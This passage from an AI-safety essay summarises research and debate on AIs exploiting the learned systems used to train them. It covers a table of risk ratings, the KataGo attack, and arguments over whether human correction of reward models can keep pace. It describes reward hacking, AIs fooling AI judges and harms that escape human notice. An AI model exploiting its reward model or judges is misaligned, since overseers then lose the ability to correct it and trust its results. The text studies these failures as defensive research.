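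Carlsmith observes that there are arguments, though underdeveloped ones, that a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless world. Nobody has yet worked out a comparable argument that a slightly wrong standard for refusing actions leads to a catastrophic grab for power, and resolving the dispute would require one. The lawbreaking example suggests it would have to show that harmful plans achieve the AI's goals better than harmless ones, and that the AI considers enough harmful plans to find one that its standard fails to rule out. Carlsmith's optimism is mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. Carlsmith says that relying on strange motives to restrain a superintelligent AI would be "extremely dangerous".

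### Training with helpers that can be fooled

An AI that refuses harmful actions still has to be trained, usually with the help of other learned systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several training proposals by how well the AI being trained could exploit those systems and how much it would gain by doing so.

| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
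|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Using AIs to help people judge an AI's work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Letting an imitator consult copies of itself, then training on the results | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the finished AI with another AI | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

*Subjective ratings, from AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems.*

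An AI has the most incentive to exploit the helper when the helper supplies its training score, and it can do so without being clever or having bad intentions. The program that attacked KataGo started from random play and was winning decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received. Imitation is safer because an imitator gains nothing by going beyond what people did, but this also limits it to about human ability. An audit gives the AI no score to maximize, but if developers adjust the training and try again whenever an AI fails, they gradually select for AIs that pass.

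FAR AI's researchers estimate a 20% chance that somebody solves this problem before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. They would count the problem as solved if nobody could exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller exploits remained.

One commenter thought that this overstated the importance of robustness, because developers can keep collecting human judgments during training. When the AI begins to exploit the reward model, people see some of the bad answers and mark them down, and the reward model learns from those judgments. It only has to be right about the kind of answers the AI currently gives, not every possible answer. Each round of correction makes a little more optimization safe. On this view, a fragile reward model just means developers need more human judgments, and larger models have so far needed fewer.

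A FAR AI researcher accepted much of this but doubted that the judgments would arrive fast enough. If people have to correct nearly every exploit separately, the number of corrections could grow exponentially. More judgments would also be needed when developers move from drawing out abilities a model already has to teaching it to outperform any human. The researcher wasn't very worried about that case, because an AI that exploits its reward model would mostly be a bad product that the company selling it would want to fix.

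A more serious worry is that the AI may get better at finding exploits while people are correcting them. In the debate about liemonds, the critic imagined an AI that finds a new exploit every 100 training steps, which people take 50 steps to correct. For those 50 steps, training rewards both the exploit and whatever habit led the AI to it. The correction changes the reward model so that the exploit no longer earns reward, but nothing penalizes the habit. After many rounds, the reward model has fewer flaws, but the AI may have had a lot of practice at finding them. The defender expected the habit to die out because ordinary good work earns reward constantly and exploits do so only occasionally. An experiment could settle this by testing whether an AI that has been through many corrections finds exploits in a new reward model faster than one that has not.

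The FAR AI researcher suggested a procedure that would avoid the problem. Developers train the AI against the current reward model for a while, then use people's judgments of its answers to improve the reward model. They discard that training, return the AI to its earlier state and train it again with the improved reward model. They repeat this until people approve of the results, and only then move on. The AI they keep has therefore received no reward for an exploit that people noticed. The procedure would be slower than ordinary training, and the researcher proposed using the difference in speed to measure how much of a burden fragile reward models are.

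This, like all human correction, works only on exploits that people can recognize. Anyone who read the essay refusals that fooled two AI judges could see that something was wrong. In Wentworth's example of killings that never make the news, people would approve the result, and the AI would move on to the next stage of training.
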